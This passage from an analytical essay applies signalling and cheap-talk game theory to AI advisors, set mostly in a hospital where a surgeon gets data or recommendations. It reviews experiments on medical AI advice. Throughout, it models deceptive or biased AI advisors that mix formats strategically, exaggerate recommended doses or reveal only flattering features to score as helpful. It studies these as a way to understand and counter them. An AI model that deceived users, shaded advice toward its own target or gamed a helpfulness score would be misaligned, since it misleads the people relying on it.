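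Overloaded users are one possible reason for payoffs like these. A surgeon with forty pages of results and ten minutes to decide may rely on the data without getting much out of it, so an advisor that shares in her success gains little from sending it. She would presumably also get less than the published 2 points, but this would not affect the result because the dominance conditions don't include the user's payoffs. Recommending is dominant for both types only if trusted data loses more than 70% of its value to the truthful type and more than 60% to the deceptive type. Experiments would be needed to test whether people use raw data that badly.

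### Very few truthful advisors

Swaminathan and Danks set the share of deceptive advisors at 0.4 to represent moderate deception, and suggest that an AI might deceive more often as it refines the tactic. Even if it did, both types in their game would keep sending data, and the user would keep relying on it, as long as more than one advisor in 21 was truthful.

With the published payoffs and a prior of 0.04, it is not an equilibrium for both types to send data. If they did, the user would believe the advisor had a 4% chance of being truthful, just below her threshold of 1/21 (about 4.8%), so she would stop relying on data. The deceptive type would then get 0.2, but could get at least 0.4 by recommending.

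In the equilibrium that replaces it, the truthful type always sends data and the deceptive type sends data with probability b. The user must be exactly at her threshold when she receives data, which requires

0.04 / (0.04 + 0.96b) = 1/21, so b = 5/6

Only deceptive advisors recommend, so the user ignores recommendations and a deceptive advisor gets 0.7 from one. It is willing to mix if data also brings it 0.7. If the user relies on data with probability x, this means

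0.2 + 0.8x = 0.7, so x = 5/8

The truthful type gets 0.5 + 1.5 × 5/8 ≈ 1.44 from sending data and would get 0.7 from recommending, so it has no reason to switch.

The user's reliance, x, depends only on the deceptive type's payoffs. If the prior fell further, to 0.01, she would still rely on data five times in eight, but the deceptive type would send data only about one time in five. The share of messages containing only data would drop from 84% to 21%. In this case, an increase in recommendations would be a sign that deceptive advisors were becoming more common.

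Both types recommending is also an equilibrium at this prior. D1 still excludes it, for the same reason as in the original game, but Banks and Sobel's weaker rule no longer does, because the user distrusts unexpected data even if her belief stays at 0.04.

A prior of 0.04 means 24 deceptive advisors for every truthful one, which may be plausible in an anonymous online market but hardly in a hospital. The prior has to be this low because the user loses only 0.1 points by relying on a deceptive advisor's data. If she lost 2 points, her threshold would be 1/2, and the deceptive type would start mixing as soon as truthful advisors were in the minority.

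The deceptive type gains nothing by mixing in this equilibrium, but it could gain by mixing if it could commit to a policy in advance. *Truth Revelation, Information Hiding, or Misinformation* (Kazıklı, Gezici and Yüksel, 2026) works out when a sender that commits does better by randomising, assuming that an indifferent receiver does what the sender prefers. On that assumption, the user would rely fully on a deceptive advisor bound to send data exactly five times in six, and the advisor's average payoff would be 5/6 × 1 + 1/6 × 0.7 = 0.95, instead of 0.7. Without the commitment, the advisor would respond to her full reliance by sending data every time, and she would stop relying on it.

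### A deceptive advisor that prefers to be ignored

In the last variation, the prior is again 0.6, and the deceptive type's payoff for sending distrusted data rises from 0.2 to 0.5. This is more than the 0.4 it gets when the user follows its recommendation, so the mirror separation becomes possible. Truthful advisors recommend and get 0.6, deceptive advisors send data and get 0.5, and neither would gain by switching.

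Five other equilibria exist alongside it.

| Truthful type recommends | Deceptive type recommends | User relies on data | User relies on recommendations | Truthful payoff | Deceptive payoff | User's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | Never | Always | Any response | 2 | 1 | 1.32 |
| Always | Never | Never | Always | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.34 |
| 29 times in 30 | Never | 1 time in 15 | Always | 0.6 | 0.53 | 0.33 |
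| Always | 3 times in 4 | Never | 2 times in 3 | 0.63 | 0.5 | 0.34 |
| 116 times in 117 | 29 times in 39 | 1 time in 10 | Half the time | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.34 |
| Always | Always | At most 2 times in 15 | Never | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.36 |

D1 rules out only the last equilibrium. It does not constrain the middle four, because advisors use both formats in each of them.

The fifth row contains the published frequencies, corrected for the small arithmetical error. They are otherwise unchanged because only an advisor's payoff is different. The user's probabilities are now valid, as they would be for any payoff between about 0.36 and 0.65 to the deceptive type for distrusted data. Swaminathan and Danks's figures therefore describe one equilibrium of a slightly different game. Everybody does poorly in that equilibrium, and the theory gives no reason to favour it over the one in the first row, in which neither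 type ever recommends.

In the mirror separation, the user learns the advisor's type for certain but gets only 0.34, compared with 1.32 when both types send data and she can't tell them apart. Truthful data is worth 2 to her and a truthful recommendation only 0.3, so she loses more from the truthful type switching from data to a recommendation than she gains from knowing the advisor's type.

This variation could represent a hospital that scores advice against patients' outcomes. A deceptive advisor would lose points when a surgeon followed its bad recommendation, but not when it gave only data, because there would be no advice to score. Such a rule would lower the payoff from a followed recommendation rather than raise the payoff from ignored data. But the condition depends only on which payoff is larger, so cutting the payoff from a followed recommendation from 0.4 to below 0.2 would also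 make the mirror separation possible.

AI advisors are not necessarily scored this way. Immorlica and colleagues point out that developers typically evaluate a chatbot on how helpful it seems during the conversation, and show how this can make accurate advice worthless. In their example, a user can buy a safe product worth 0 or a risky one with two features, each equally likely to be good or bad. The risky product is worth 2 if both features are good and −1 otherwise. The AI can reveal only one feature and can't misreport it. Its score is how much that feature improves the choice the user expects to make.

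Revealing a bad feature scores 0, because the user would have bought the safe product anyway. Revealing a good feature scores 0.5, because the risky product then appears equally likely to be worth 2 or −1. The AI therefore reveals a good feature whenever there is one. A user who understands this learns only that the features are not both bad. The risky product is worth 2 in one of the three remaining cases and −1 in the other two, which averages 0, so the advice leaves her no better off. Immorlica and colleagues suggest that judging satisfaction after the user has acted could avoid this problem.

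### A format must cost one type more

The choice of format separates the types only if one type loses more by choosing a given format, relative to what it gains, than the other does. The user responds to a message the same way whichever type sent it, so two types with identical payoffs would rank the formats identically and could choose different ones only if both were indifferent.

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) models education as a signal, and its central assumption is that education costs less for more productive workers. In Spence's example, workers in one group produce 1 unit and workers in the other produce 2, but an employer can't tell them apart when hiring. An amount y of education costs the less productive group y and the more productive group y/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y* of education and 1 to everyone else. The less productive workers get no education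 if 1 > 2 − y*, and the more productive workers get y* if 2 − y*/2 > 1. Both conditions hold when y* is between 1 and 2. If education cost both groups y, the first condition would require y* to be above 1 and the second below 1, so no level of education would separate them.

Spence (1981), in *Signaling, Screening, and Information*, gives the same result in letters. If the groups' productivities are f₁ and f₂, and a year of education costs them c₁ and c₂, a level e* separates them when

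(f₂ − f₁)/c₁ < e* < (f₂ − f₁)/c₂

The range shrinks as the two costs approach each other and disappears when they are equal.

Separation can be wasteful in Spence's model too. Education adds nothing to productivity in the 1973 example, and without it every worker would earn the average product. If fewer than half of the workers are in the less productive group, that average is above 1.5. With signalling, the less productive workers get 1 and the more productive ones get less than 1.5 after the cost of their education, so everyone is worse off. The 1981 paper contrasts this with cases where the information is useful because it puts people in jobs that suit them. Among the variations above, the separation with truthful data has this advantage, because the user gains by acting differently towards each type.

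Spence's condition concerns the difference in costs between types, so a truthful advisor may have no cost. When truthful advisors send data in the first variation, they get 2, the highest payoff in the game. In *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023) prove more generally, for models of animal communication, that an honest signal can have no cost or even benefit the animal that sends it, provided that a dishonest animal would lose by sending it.

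*Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling* (Számadó, Samu and Takács, 2022) tested this with 196 students in a game with two types, two signals and two responses. A sender won 1,200 Hungarian forints if the receiver gave it a resource, and the receiver won the same amount for giving to a high-quality sender or refusing a low-quality one. In one condition, the more intense signal cost low-quality senders 1,500 forints more than the other signal, but cost high-quality senders only 200 more. Senders' signals then matched their types 71% of the time, compared with 56% when the extra cost was 1,500 for both types and 49% when there was no extra cost. It made no significant difference whether high-quality senders paid 100 forints for the intense signal, got it free or earned 100 from it.

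The second finding is weaker than it looks, because a range of 200 forints is small compared with a prize of 1,200. Separation was also far from complete. Even in the favourable condition, receivers made the right decision only 58% of the time, and about a third of high-quality senders still did not use the intense signal in the last rounds.

### When AI makes a signal cheap

In Immorlica and colleagues' model, recommendation letters only partly separate strong students from typical ones, and AI assistance makes the letters less useful. A student is equally likely to be strong or typical, and the professor knows which but the employer does not. Writing a strong letter lowers the professor's payoff by 4, while writing a weak one leaves it unchanged. The professor gains 10 if a strong student gets the job and 6 if a typical one does. The employer gains 1 by hiring a strong student and loses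 2 by hiring a typical one.

In the informative equilibrium, the professor writes strong letters for all strong students and half of the typical ones. A student with a strong letter therefore has a 2/3 chance of being strong, which leaves the employer indifferent between hiring and not hiring. She hires after two thirds of strong letters, so a strong letter for a typical student gives the professor an expected payoff of 6 × 2/3 − 4 = 0, the same as a weak one.

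Now an AI tool cuts the cost of a strong letter from 4 to 1. If the employer still hired two thirds of the time, the professor would write strong letters for everyone. The chance of being hired must fall to 1/6 to keep the professor indifferent about typical students. The professor's expected payoff then falls from 4/3 to 1/3, even though strong letters are easier to write.

The letter is as informative as before. The professor still writes one for half of the typical students, and a student with a letter still has a 2/3 chance of being strong. The employer's response does change, just as the user's reliance on data in the game with few truthful advisors depended only on the deceptive type's payoffs. The employer's expected payoff is 0 before and after, so only the professor and the students lose.

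A strong letter costs the same for both kinds of student in this example, but the professor gains more from placing a strong student, so the cost is smaller relative to the gain. If the letter cost 7, the professor would write it only for strong students, which would separate the two kinds completely. A cost of 4 is too low for complete separation.

Job applications on Freelancer.com, an online market for short-term work, suggest that something similar has happened in practice. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) measured how closely workers' applications for coding jobs matched the job posts. Before language models became common, an application that was one standard deviation more tailored improved a worker's chances as much as bidding $26 less. Tailoring also predicted whether the worker would complete the job. Afterwards, employers' willingness to pay for tailoring fell sharply,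 and it no longer predicted completion.

Galdin and Silbert then used a model fitted to the earlier data to simulate a market in which applications carry no information about ability. Workers in the top fifth by ability were hired 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Workers as a group lost 4% of their surplus, while employers gained slightly because wages fell. The simulation includes only the loss of the signal, not other effects of AI such as higher productivity, so these figures do not measure how hiring actually changed.

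*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) studies the same platform's introduction of an AI tool for writing cover letters. The correlation between tailoring and callbacks fell by 52%, and employers gave more weight to workers' past jobs.

An AI advisor is in much the same position as these applicants, since it can write "operate" as easily when it is deceptive as when it is truthful. Its choice of format can reveal its type only if deceptive and truthful advisors face different consequences after the message, such as from an audit that penalises bad advice or a laboratory check that exposes doctored results. Without such consequences, a surgeon may have to look at the advisor's record, as the employers did with the applicants.

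## Do people decide better with data or with recommendations?

Neither format is better in every setting. Recommendations have improved some medical decisions, but they have also passed on the AI's errors, and in some experiments they did not change accuracy. The experiment closest to the hospital game does not support payoffs like the published ones, in which trusted data is worth far more to the user than a trusted recommendation.

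Direct comparisons are rare. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a 2026 review, lists only two studies that compared styles of advice.

### Biased advice in softer words

Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, asked 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts to read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis line. Each call concerned a man in a mental health emergency, whose race and religion varied at random, and participants chose between sending medical help and calling the police. One group had no AI advice. The others saw the output of a language model that either treated everyone alike or, after training on biased examples, suggested the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. This output was either prescriptive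 ("our model thinks you should call for police help") or descriptive (a flag for risk of violence).

Without AI, participants showed no racial or religious bias. With biased prescriptive advice, clinicians' odds of calling the police were 1.54 times as high for African-American men as for white men, and 1.49 times as high for Muslim men as for men whose religion the summary didn't mention. With biased flags, neither difference was statistically significant.

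The case for flags is weaker than that contrast suggests. The odds ratio for race was still 1.12 with flags, and its confidence interval overlaps widely with the one for prescriptive advice. The formats differed more clearly in how often people followed them. A biased recommendation to call the police nearly tripled the odds that a clinician would do so, while a biased flag had no detectable effect.

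But the softer wording also weakened good advice. An unbiased recommendation to call the police raised non-experts' odds of calling by a factor of 2.87, compared with a statistically insignificant 1.18 for an unbiased flag. Non-experts therefore avoided the biased model's errors largely by ignoring flags from the unbiased model too, though clinicians followed unbiased flags somewhat (a factor of 1.57). A flag also isn't raw data, since it gives the model's judgement of the risk. Because the experiment had no right answers, it measured influence and bias rather than accuracy.

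### Advice on top of data

Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, came closer to the choice in the hospital game. They gave 35 trauma providers 12 simulated cases of injured children and limited time to decide whether each child needed a blood transfusion or neurosurgery. The screen showed a summary of the patient's information in some cases, the summary followed by a recommendation in others, and no AI support in the rest. About a quarter of the recommendations were wrong.

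Compared with no support, the summary and recommendation together multiplied the odds of a correct decision by 1.80. The summary alone multiplied them by 1.26, which was not a significant increase. The odds were 1.44 times higher with both than with the summary alone, but this difference was not significant either (p = 0.15).

It is also unclear whether the advice itself improved decisions. The recommendation appeared only at the end of each case, and the screens were the same until then. Yet among final answers that participants had chosen before that point, 64% were right in cases where a recommendation followed and 55% in cases with a summary alone. People who corrected a wrong answer after seeing the advice dropped out of this comparison, which could explain some of the gap, but there were only 16 such corrections. Correct recommendations did not lead to significantly better decisions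 than incorrect ones. Several participants said a conflicting recommendation prompted them to think again, which might help even when the recommendation is wrong.

Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, found more evidence of this. They gave 228 critical care physicians up to six difficult cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their AI performed poorly on these cases. Each physician decided one case without advice and saw one of three kinds of advice on the others. Five experts had scored every possible treatment in advance.

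| Advice | Physicians' optimal choices | Optimal choices if they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |
| None | 47.1% | |

Physicians who saw a single recommendation made significantly better decisions than those who saw options to avoid. Their decisions were also better than unaided ones, but that difference could be due to chance. They were far better than the recommendations themselves. When a recommendation was poor, physicians tended to choose a treatment close to it, not the recommended treatment itself, and these adjusted plans were usually much better than plans further from the recommendation. One physician wrote that the AI "made me spend more time thinking about the patient".

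This looks like the opposite of what Adam and colleagues found, where the more prescriptive format made decisions worse. The results may differ because a physician can give a little less fluid than the AI suggests, while someone deciding whether to call the police has no middle option. Deciding whether to operate for appendicitis is more like the police decision. However, none of the sepsis physicians saw the AI's data without its advice, so that experiment compares stronger advice with weaker advice rather than advice with data.

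### Same accuracy, different mistakes

Two formats can lead to equally accurate decisions but different errors. In an online experiment reported in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), 290 people judged whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme. Some had no AI help, some could explore evidence from an AI without seeing a recommendation, and others saw a recommendation, with or without further information. The AI was right 70% of the time.

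Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. But people who saw recommendations needed less evidence before they said a theme was present, while those who saw only evidence kept about the same threshold as people with no AI. Benk and Miller call the lower threshold a hidden bias. It isn't necessarily harmful, because participants without AI were very cautious and missed many real themes. A surgeon with a lower threshold would perform more unnecessary operations but miss fewer cases of appendicitis, and whether that is better depends on which mistake is worse.

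People also took longer to decide with evidence alone, averaging 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 seconds with a recommendation alone.

### Counting the same evidence twice

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of data and AI assessments separately. They asked 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays with or without the patient's clinical history, and with or without an AI's estimate of the probability of disease. The history reduced the radiologists' average error by 4%, measured against the judgement of five specialists. The AI's estimates made no significant difference on average, even though the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists.

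The radiologists' answers moved towards the AI's estimates, so they were not simply ignoring it. They did better when the AI was confident that a disease was absent and worse when it was unsure. In the model that best fits their behaviour, the radiologists make two errors. They give the AI's estimate too little weight, and they treat it as independent of their own reading, although both come from the same X-ray.

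Correlation neglect means treating overlapping evidence as independent, and it can make good information harmful. Suppose the severity of an illness varies between patients, and a blood test measures it with an error as large as that variation. A surgeon sees a result 6 points above average. On average, half of such an excess is error, so her best estimate is 3 points above average. The AI then reads the same result and also reports 6. She mistakes this for a second test and averages the population average of 0 with two readings of 6, which gives 4 instead of 3.

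Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, give a formula for the cost of this mistake. Precision is 1 divided by the variance, so a more precise signal has less error. Let T be the combined precision of the surgeon's prior knowledge, her own signal and the AI's signal, let τ be the precision of the AI's signal, and let λ be the share of the AI's information that she already has. Her expected squared error is then

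1/T + 2λτ/T²

In the example, all three precisions are 1 and the overlap is complete, so T = 3 and λ = 1. Her error is 1/3 + 2/9 ≈ 0.556. Without the AI it would have been 0.5, so an accurate report from an honest AI has made her worse off. If only half of the AI's information overlapped with hers, her error would fall to 0.44. At an overlap of three quarters, it would be the same as without the AI.

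More generally, an AI of any accuracy helps such a user if she already has less than half of its information. If she has more than half, a weak AI makes her decisions worse. This is a particular risk in the published game, where the recommendation arrives with the data behind it. A surgeon who reads the results, forms a view and then sees "operate" may take the advice as independent confirmation. Her information would overlap less with the AI's if the AI also drew on thousands of earlier patients she has never seen.

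One way to avoid the problem is to have a person and an AI judge each case separately and, when they disagree, let a second person decide. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, 2026) tested this procedure on ten datasets, from fields including medical diagnosis and misinformation. In all ten, it was more accurate than giving people the AI's advice. Some of that advantage may come from the extra person, whom a hospital would have to pay.

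### When more data makes things worse

Raw data helps only if the user knows what it means. *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* (Noti, Donahue and colleagues, 2025) models an algorithm that decides which tests a doctor sees, and a doctor who estimates the patient's risk from them. In the paper's example, the correct weights for three tests are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, but the doctor believes they are 0.8, 0.2 and 0.15.

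A test she doesn't see adds the square of its correct weight to her expected squared error, and a test she sees adds the square of her mistake about the weight. The most informative test has a correct weight of 0.3, but she gives it 0.8, so it adds 0.3² = 0.09 when hidden and (0.8 − 0.3)² = 0.25 when shown. Her total error is 0.14 if she sees no tests, 0.2525 if she sees all three, and 0.0925 if she sees only the two less informative ones.

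An honest recommendation would avoid this problem, because the AI could apply the correct weights itself. But hiding the most informative test prevents her from learning how to use it. If using it once were enough to correct her beliefs, showing all three tests would lead to a lower total error after only three patients (0.2525 instead of 0.2725).

*Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making* (Guo and Spiess, 2026) studies an algorithm that picks out a few facts for each case. In a simulation based on about 1,500 homes around Minneapolis and St Paul, highlighting up to ten features chosen for each home led to smaller errors than revealing all 43. A true fact can mislead the user if the home is unusual for its kind, and the algorithm can leave such facts out. To do this, it must know more about the right answer than the user does. A deceptive advisor could use the same knowledge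 to mislead her with accurate data.

The simulation involved no real people, and the best choice of features depends on how people interpret them. A sophisticated user in this model considers why the algorithm chose the features, while a naive user takes them at face value. Guo and Spiess show that highlighting designed for sophisticated users can perform arbitrarily badly with naive ones. Equilibrium models of advice assume sophisticated users, so the formats that do best in them may fail with actual surgeons.

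*Should I Stay or Should I Show?* (Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring the value of extra information as the user's expected error without it minus her expected error with it. The system learns to predict this difference for each case and reveals the information only where the predicted difference is positive, starting with the largest gains if the amount it can reveal is limited. In tests on benchmark datasets, this worked better than revealing everything or nothing. In two user studies, decisions were at least as good when the system chose what to reveal as when participants chose for themselves, but the advantage varied between tasks. One possible reason is that people were less inclined to follow an AI prediction that appeared automatically than one they had asked for.

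### Advice of unknown quality

A user who can't tell how good an advisor is may do worse with its advice than on her own. Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024) showed this in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, using transcripts from *To Tell the Truth*, a 1950s American television show in which three contestants claim to be the same person and two of them are lying. Participants guessed who was telling the truth in five transcripts, then saw an AI's guesses and could switch to them. The AI was right 20%, 40% or 60% of the time, while random guessing would be right a third of the time. Only some participants knew the AI's accuracy.

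With the 20% advisor, participants who didn't know its accuracy guessed significantly less accurately than they did unaided. Telling them the accuracy prevented the drop. The 60% advisor improved their guesses whether or not they knew its accuracy, and the 40% advisor produced no significant change. Participants expected the AI to be good at detecting lies, so disclosure mattered only when the AI fell short of those expectations.

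The researchers created the three advisors by selecting transcripts on which the language model GPT-4 had guessed correctly or incorrectly. The worst advisor's transcripts were also harder for people, whose own guesses on them were below chance. This difference in difficulty limits comparisons between advisors, but it doesn't explain the drop, which was measured against the same participants' guesses on the same transcripts.

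### What the findings do to the payoffs

These results are mainly relevant to the user's payoffs. In the published table, she gets 2 from relying on a truthful advisor's data but only 0.3 from relying on its recommendation. In the trauma experiment, where both displays contained the same patient information, the estimate favoured recommendations, which is a reason to raise the 0.3. If it rose to 1.2, following a truthful recommendation would gain her 1 point over ignoring it, up from 0.1. Her threshold for following recommendations would fall from 2/3 to 0.2/1.2, or 1/6, so at the prior of 0.6 she would follow them if both types of advisor sent them. Under D1, both types would still send only data, because their own payoffs would not have changed.

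Double counting brings the payoff from a truthful recommendation back down, and unfamiliar data lowers the payoff of 2. In the sepsis experiment, following every recommendation would have left physicians about 15 percentage points worse off than deciding unaided, but they did best by treating the recommendation as a starting point. The game doesn't include this response, and a user who can do it gets more from a weak recommendation than from either of the two responses the game does include. In the lie-detection experiment, participants went wrong by overestimating the advisor, which is a mistake about the prior. The game assumes the user knows the prior.

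None of these experiments measured the advisor's payoffs, so they can't show whether recommending is dominant. Even if a truthful advisor shares in the user's success, the trauma experiment is too small to show whether data loses enough of its value to make recommending dominant. Its results are compatible with the summary alone being worth nothing, or being worth nearly as much as the summary with a recommendation.

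The experimenters also chose the format, so participants had no reason to wonder why an advisor had sent only data. The experiments therefore did not measure what users would infer if the advisor made that choice. Accuracy also doesn't capture how much people value keeping control. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) asked 121 people which of three AI advisors they would use for various everyday tasks. Respondents rejected all three in 12% of choices when the AI would only be consulted, and in 38% when it would act on their behalf.

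## How much can a recommendation convey when the advisor may want something else?

An advisor that wants a slightly different decision than the user does can still give her useful advice, but only in broad terms. If she isn't sure what it wants, even an advisor that shares her goals may do best by recommending something milder than the truth. A recommendation that turns out to be literally true therefore doesn't show that the advisor shares her goals.

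The published game can't produce either result, because its recommendations have no content. Suppose instead that a surgeon has to choose a dose of antibiotic on a scale from 0 to 1. The right dose, ω, differs from patient to patient, and every value is equally likely. Only the AI knows ω. The surgeon's loss is the squared difference between the dose she gives and ω. The AI's target is ω + b, perhaps because its developers penalised it for infections but not for side effects, and its loss is the squared difference between her dose and that target. The surgeon knows b but can't check the advice. They interact only once, so the AI has no reputation to protect.

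*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses games in which an advisor's interests only partly overlap with the decision-maker's. When an AI recommends a dose to a surgeon, its cheap talk can carry information because both want a higher dose for a patient who needs more. But in equilibrium, the recommendation reveals only which of several intervals contains the right dose.

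### Why exact advice unravels

Suppose b is 0.12 and the surgeon takes every report literally. For a patient who needs 0.50, the AI reports 0.62, because that is the dose it wants her to give. If she learns to subtract 0.12, it reports 0.74. A cleverer discount wouldn't help, because if she could work out the exact dose each patient needs from the AI's messages, the AI could send the message meant for a patient who needs 0.12 more, and she would give the dose it wanted. The same argument rules out exact advice for any positive b.

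Broad categories can survive because exaggerating then means a large jump. Suppose the AI says only "low" or "high", with a cut-off at t. After "low", the surgeon's best dose is the average of that interval, t/2. After "high", it is (1 + t)/2. For a patient exactly at the cut-off, the AI must be indifferent between the two words, so the dose it wants must lie halfway between the two doses she would give:

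t + b = ½ × [t/2 + (1 + t)/2], so t = 1/2 − 2b

With b at 0.12, the cut-off is 0.26, and the doses are 0.13 for "low" and 0.63 for "high". If a patient needs 0.20, the AI wants 0.32. It says "low" because that dose is only 0.19 below what it wants, while the "high" dose is 0.31 above. If a patient needs 0.30, the AI wants 0.42, which is closer to 0.63 than to 0.13, so it says "high".

The AI never misuses the two words, but "high" covers 74% of patients, including one who needs 0.30 and gets more than twice that.

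Within an interval of length ℓ, the surgeon's squared error averages ℓ²/12, and a patient falls in that interval with probability ℓ. Her overall mean squared error is therefore (0.26³ + 0.74³)/12, or about 0.035. Without advice she would give everyone 0.5, and her error would be 1/12, or about 0.083, so a biased advisor using two words reduces her error by 58%.

The AI's loss is always 0.0144 (b²) more than the surgeon's, because her doses are right on average and the AI's ideal dose is always 0.12 above the right one. The AI loses about 0.050 with the two words and 0.098 if she ignores it. If it could prove the right dose every time, it would lose only 0.0144, so its freedom to exaggerate hurts the AI as well as the surgeon.

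### How finely the advisor can speak

With a smaller bias, the AI can use more categories. Let the cut-offs be t₁, t₂ and so on, and let aⱼ be the surgeon's dose for the interval that ends at tⱼ. The condition at each cut-off is the same as before:

tⱼ + b = (aⱼ + aⱼ₊₁)/2

Each dose is the midpoint of its interval, and substituting the midpoints gives

tⱼ₊₁ − tⱼ = (tⱼ − tⱼ₋₁) + 4b

Each interval is 4b longer than the one below it. At a cut-off, the AI wants a dose slightly above what the patient needs, so if the intervals were equal, it would recommend the higher dose. A wider upper interval puts the higher dose far enough above the one the AI wants that the AI no longer prefers it to the lower dose.

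If there are N intervals and the first has length ℓ₁, their lengths add up to Nℓ₁ + 2bN(N − 1), which must equal 1. Since ℓ₁ must be positive, 2bN(N − 1) must be less than 1. When b is 0.12, this expression equals 0.48 for two intervals and 1.44 for three, so two is the maximum. Once b reaches 0.25, even two intervals are impossible, so the advice conveys nothing.

*Truthful AI Advisors*, which uses this version of the game to test language models, lists the most informative equilibrium for several biases.

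| Bias (b) | Intervals | Cut-offs | User's mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.023, 0.086, 0.189, 0.331, 0.514, 0.737 | 0.0033 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.01, 0.18, 0.51 | 0.0132 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.013, 0.347 | 0.0263 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.26 | 0.0352 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | None | 0.0833 |

An AI advisor biased towards high doses can make fine distinctions only among low ones, so the surgeon learns most when it recommends a low dose. At a bias of 0.04, the AI can single out patients who need less than 0.01, but it can give only one recommendation for all patients who need more than 0.51.

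These are the best cases, but equilibria with fewer intervals also exist, including one in which the AI babbles and the surgeon ignores it. Dean (2017) points out in the lecture notes *Cheap Talk* that only a further refinement can rule out babbling. Crawford and Sobel show, under some further assumptions, that before the advisor learns the facts, both players prefer the equilibrium with the most intervals. If they coordinate on it, the user does better as their interests become more similar. Kono and Kandori (2021) found and corrected errors in the original proof that equilibria of this form exist, without changing the result.

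If lying reduced the advisor's payoff, that would help, but only partly. In *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, senders whose payoff falls when they misreport use inflated language, and the receiver still can't always recover the truth.

### When the user doesn't know the bias

In Crawford and Sobel's model, the receiver knows exactly how far the sender's wishes differ from her own, but a surgeon may not know how developers rewarded an AI. In one version of the model in *Truth and Deception* (2026), the receiver is uncertain how much the sender gains from biased advice. A high report could then mean that the true value is high or that this sender has a lot to gain from exaggerating. The receiver can still correct for the average bias, but the uncertainty adds noise, which matters more when she responds more strongly to reports.

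Uncertainty about motives also changes what a well-meaning advisor should say. Ballyk (2025), in *Strategic Communication Under Perceived Misalignment of Interests*, models an advisor that wants exactly what the user wants but can't prove it. Each of three possible states has a matching action. In a hospital, action 1 could be to wait, action 2 to give antibiotics and action 3 to operate. The user, here a surgeon, can only accept the recommendation or stay with her default, which is to wait. The further her action is from what the patient needs, the lower her payoff.

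With probability p, the advisor is aligned, meaning that it knows what the patient needs and has the same payoff as the surgeon. Otherwise, it always recommends surgery. Ballyk suggests that such an advisor could be chasing a commission, or could mean well but give every client the same advice without looking into the case. Let q₁, q₂ and q₃ be the probabilities that waiting, antibiotics and surgery, respectively, are right, with q₃ ≤ q₁.

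In the trusting equilibrium, the aligned advisor always tells the truth and the surgeon accepts every recommendation. To see when this works, consider her choice after "operate". If the patient needs antibiotics, operating and waiting are equally far off, so that case doesn't affect her decision. What matters is whether the chance that surgery is right exceeds the chance that the patient needs nothing and an indiscriminate advisor has recommended surgery anyway. She accepts if

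q₃ ≥ q₁(1 − p)

Ballyk's experiment sets q₁ at 0.45, q₂ at 0.35, q₃ at 0.20 and p at 1/3. The right-hand side is then 0.30, so the surgeon would refuse to operate and the trusting equilibrium doesn't exist. It could exist only if at least five in nine advisors were aligned.

In the wary equilibrium, the surgeon accepts a recommendation of antibiotics but rejects one of surgery. If a patient needs surgery and an aligned advisor recommends it, the surgeon waits, which is two steps from the right action. If the advisor recommends antibiotics, she gives them, which is only one step away. The aligned advisor therefore recommends antibiotics for this patient, purely for the patient's benefit. Only indiscriminate advisors recommend surgery, so the surgeon is right to reject that recommendation.

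This equilibrium exists for every value of p, including those that also allow the trusting equilibrium, so a hospital in which nearly all advisors are aligned could still be stuck in it. Ballyk shows that it also exists if the other type chooses its advice freely, rather than mechanically, and earns a bonus whenever the user takes action 3.

The limit on the surgeon's options matters more. Ballyk shows that the wary equilibrium survives when she can take any action, provided that waiting is her best choice before any advice and antibiotics are at least as likely to be right as surgery. The first condition fails in the experiment, where antibiotics would be the best choice for a surgeon with no advice. If she were free to choose, the aligned advisor could recommend surgery truthfully and she would soften the advice herself by giving antibiotics, so the outcome would be the same.

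### Do people shade their advice?

Ballyk tested the game on 136 students at the University of Toronto, presenting it as a puzzle about which of three sprinklers to turn on to water a seed. Half played users and half played aligned advisors, while a computer always recommended sprinkler 3. Users earned $16 for the right sprinkler, $13 for one next to it and $10 for one two places away. Advisors earned the same amount when their recommendation was the one that reached the user.

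On average, 70% of users played the wary strategy in each round, so shading was profitable. When sprinkler 3 was the right choice, advisors who recommended sprinkler 2 could expect to earn $1.41 more than those who told the truth.

In the first round, 63% of advisors simply told the truth, and only 21% gave the optimal advice. After each round, they saw how their partner would have responded to every recommendation, but by round twenty still only 45% gave the optimal advice. More than a third of advisors did not give it in any of the twenty rounds.

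Ballyk then added a round in which advisors could make their advice depend on the user's strategy. Against a user who would accept sprinkler 2 and reject sprinkler 3, 78% gave the optimal advice. Most advisors therefore knew how to respond to a wary user and were willing to slightly distort the truth. Ballyk concludes that they had not thought about the user's response earlier because nothing drew their attention to it.

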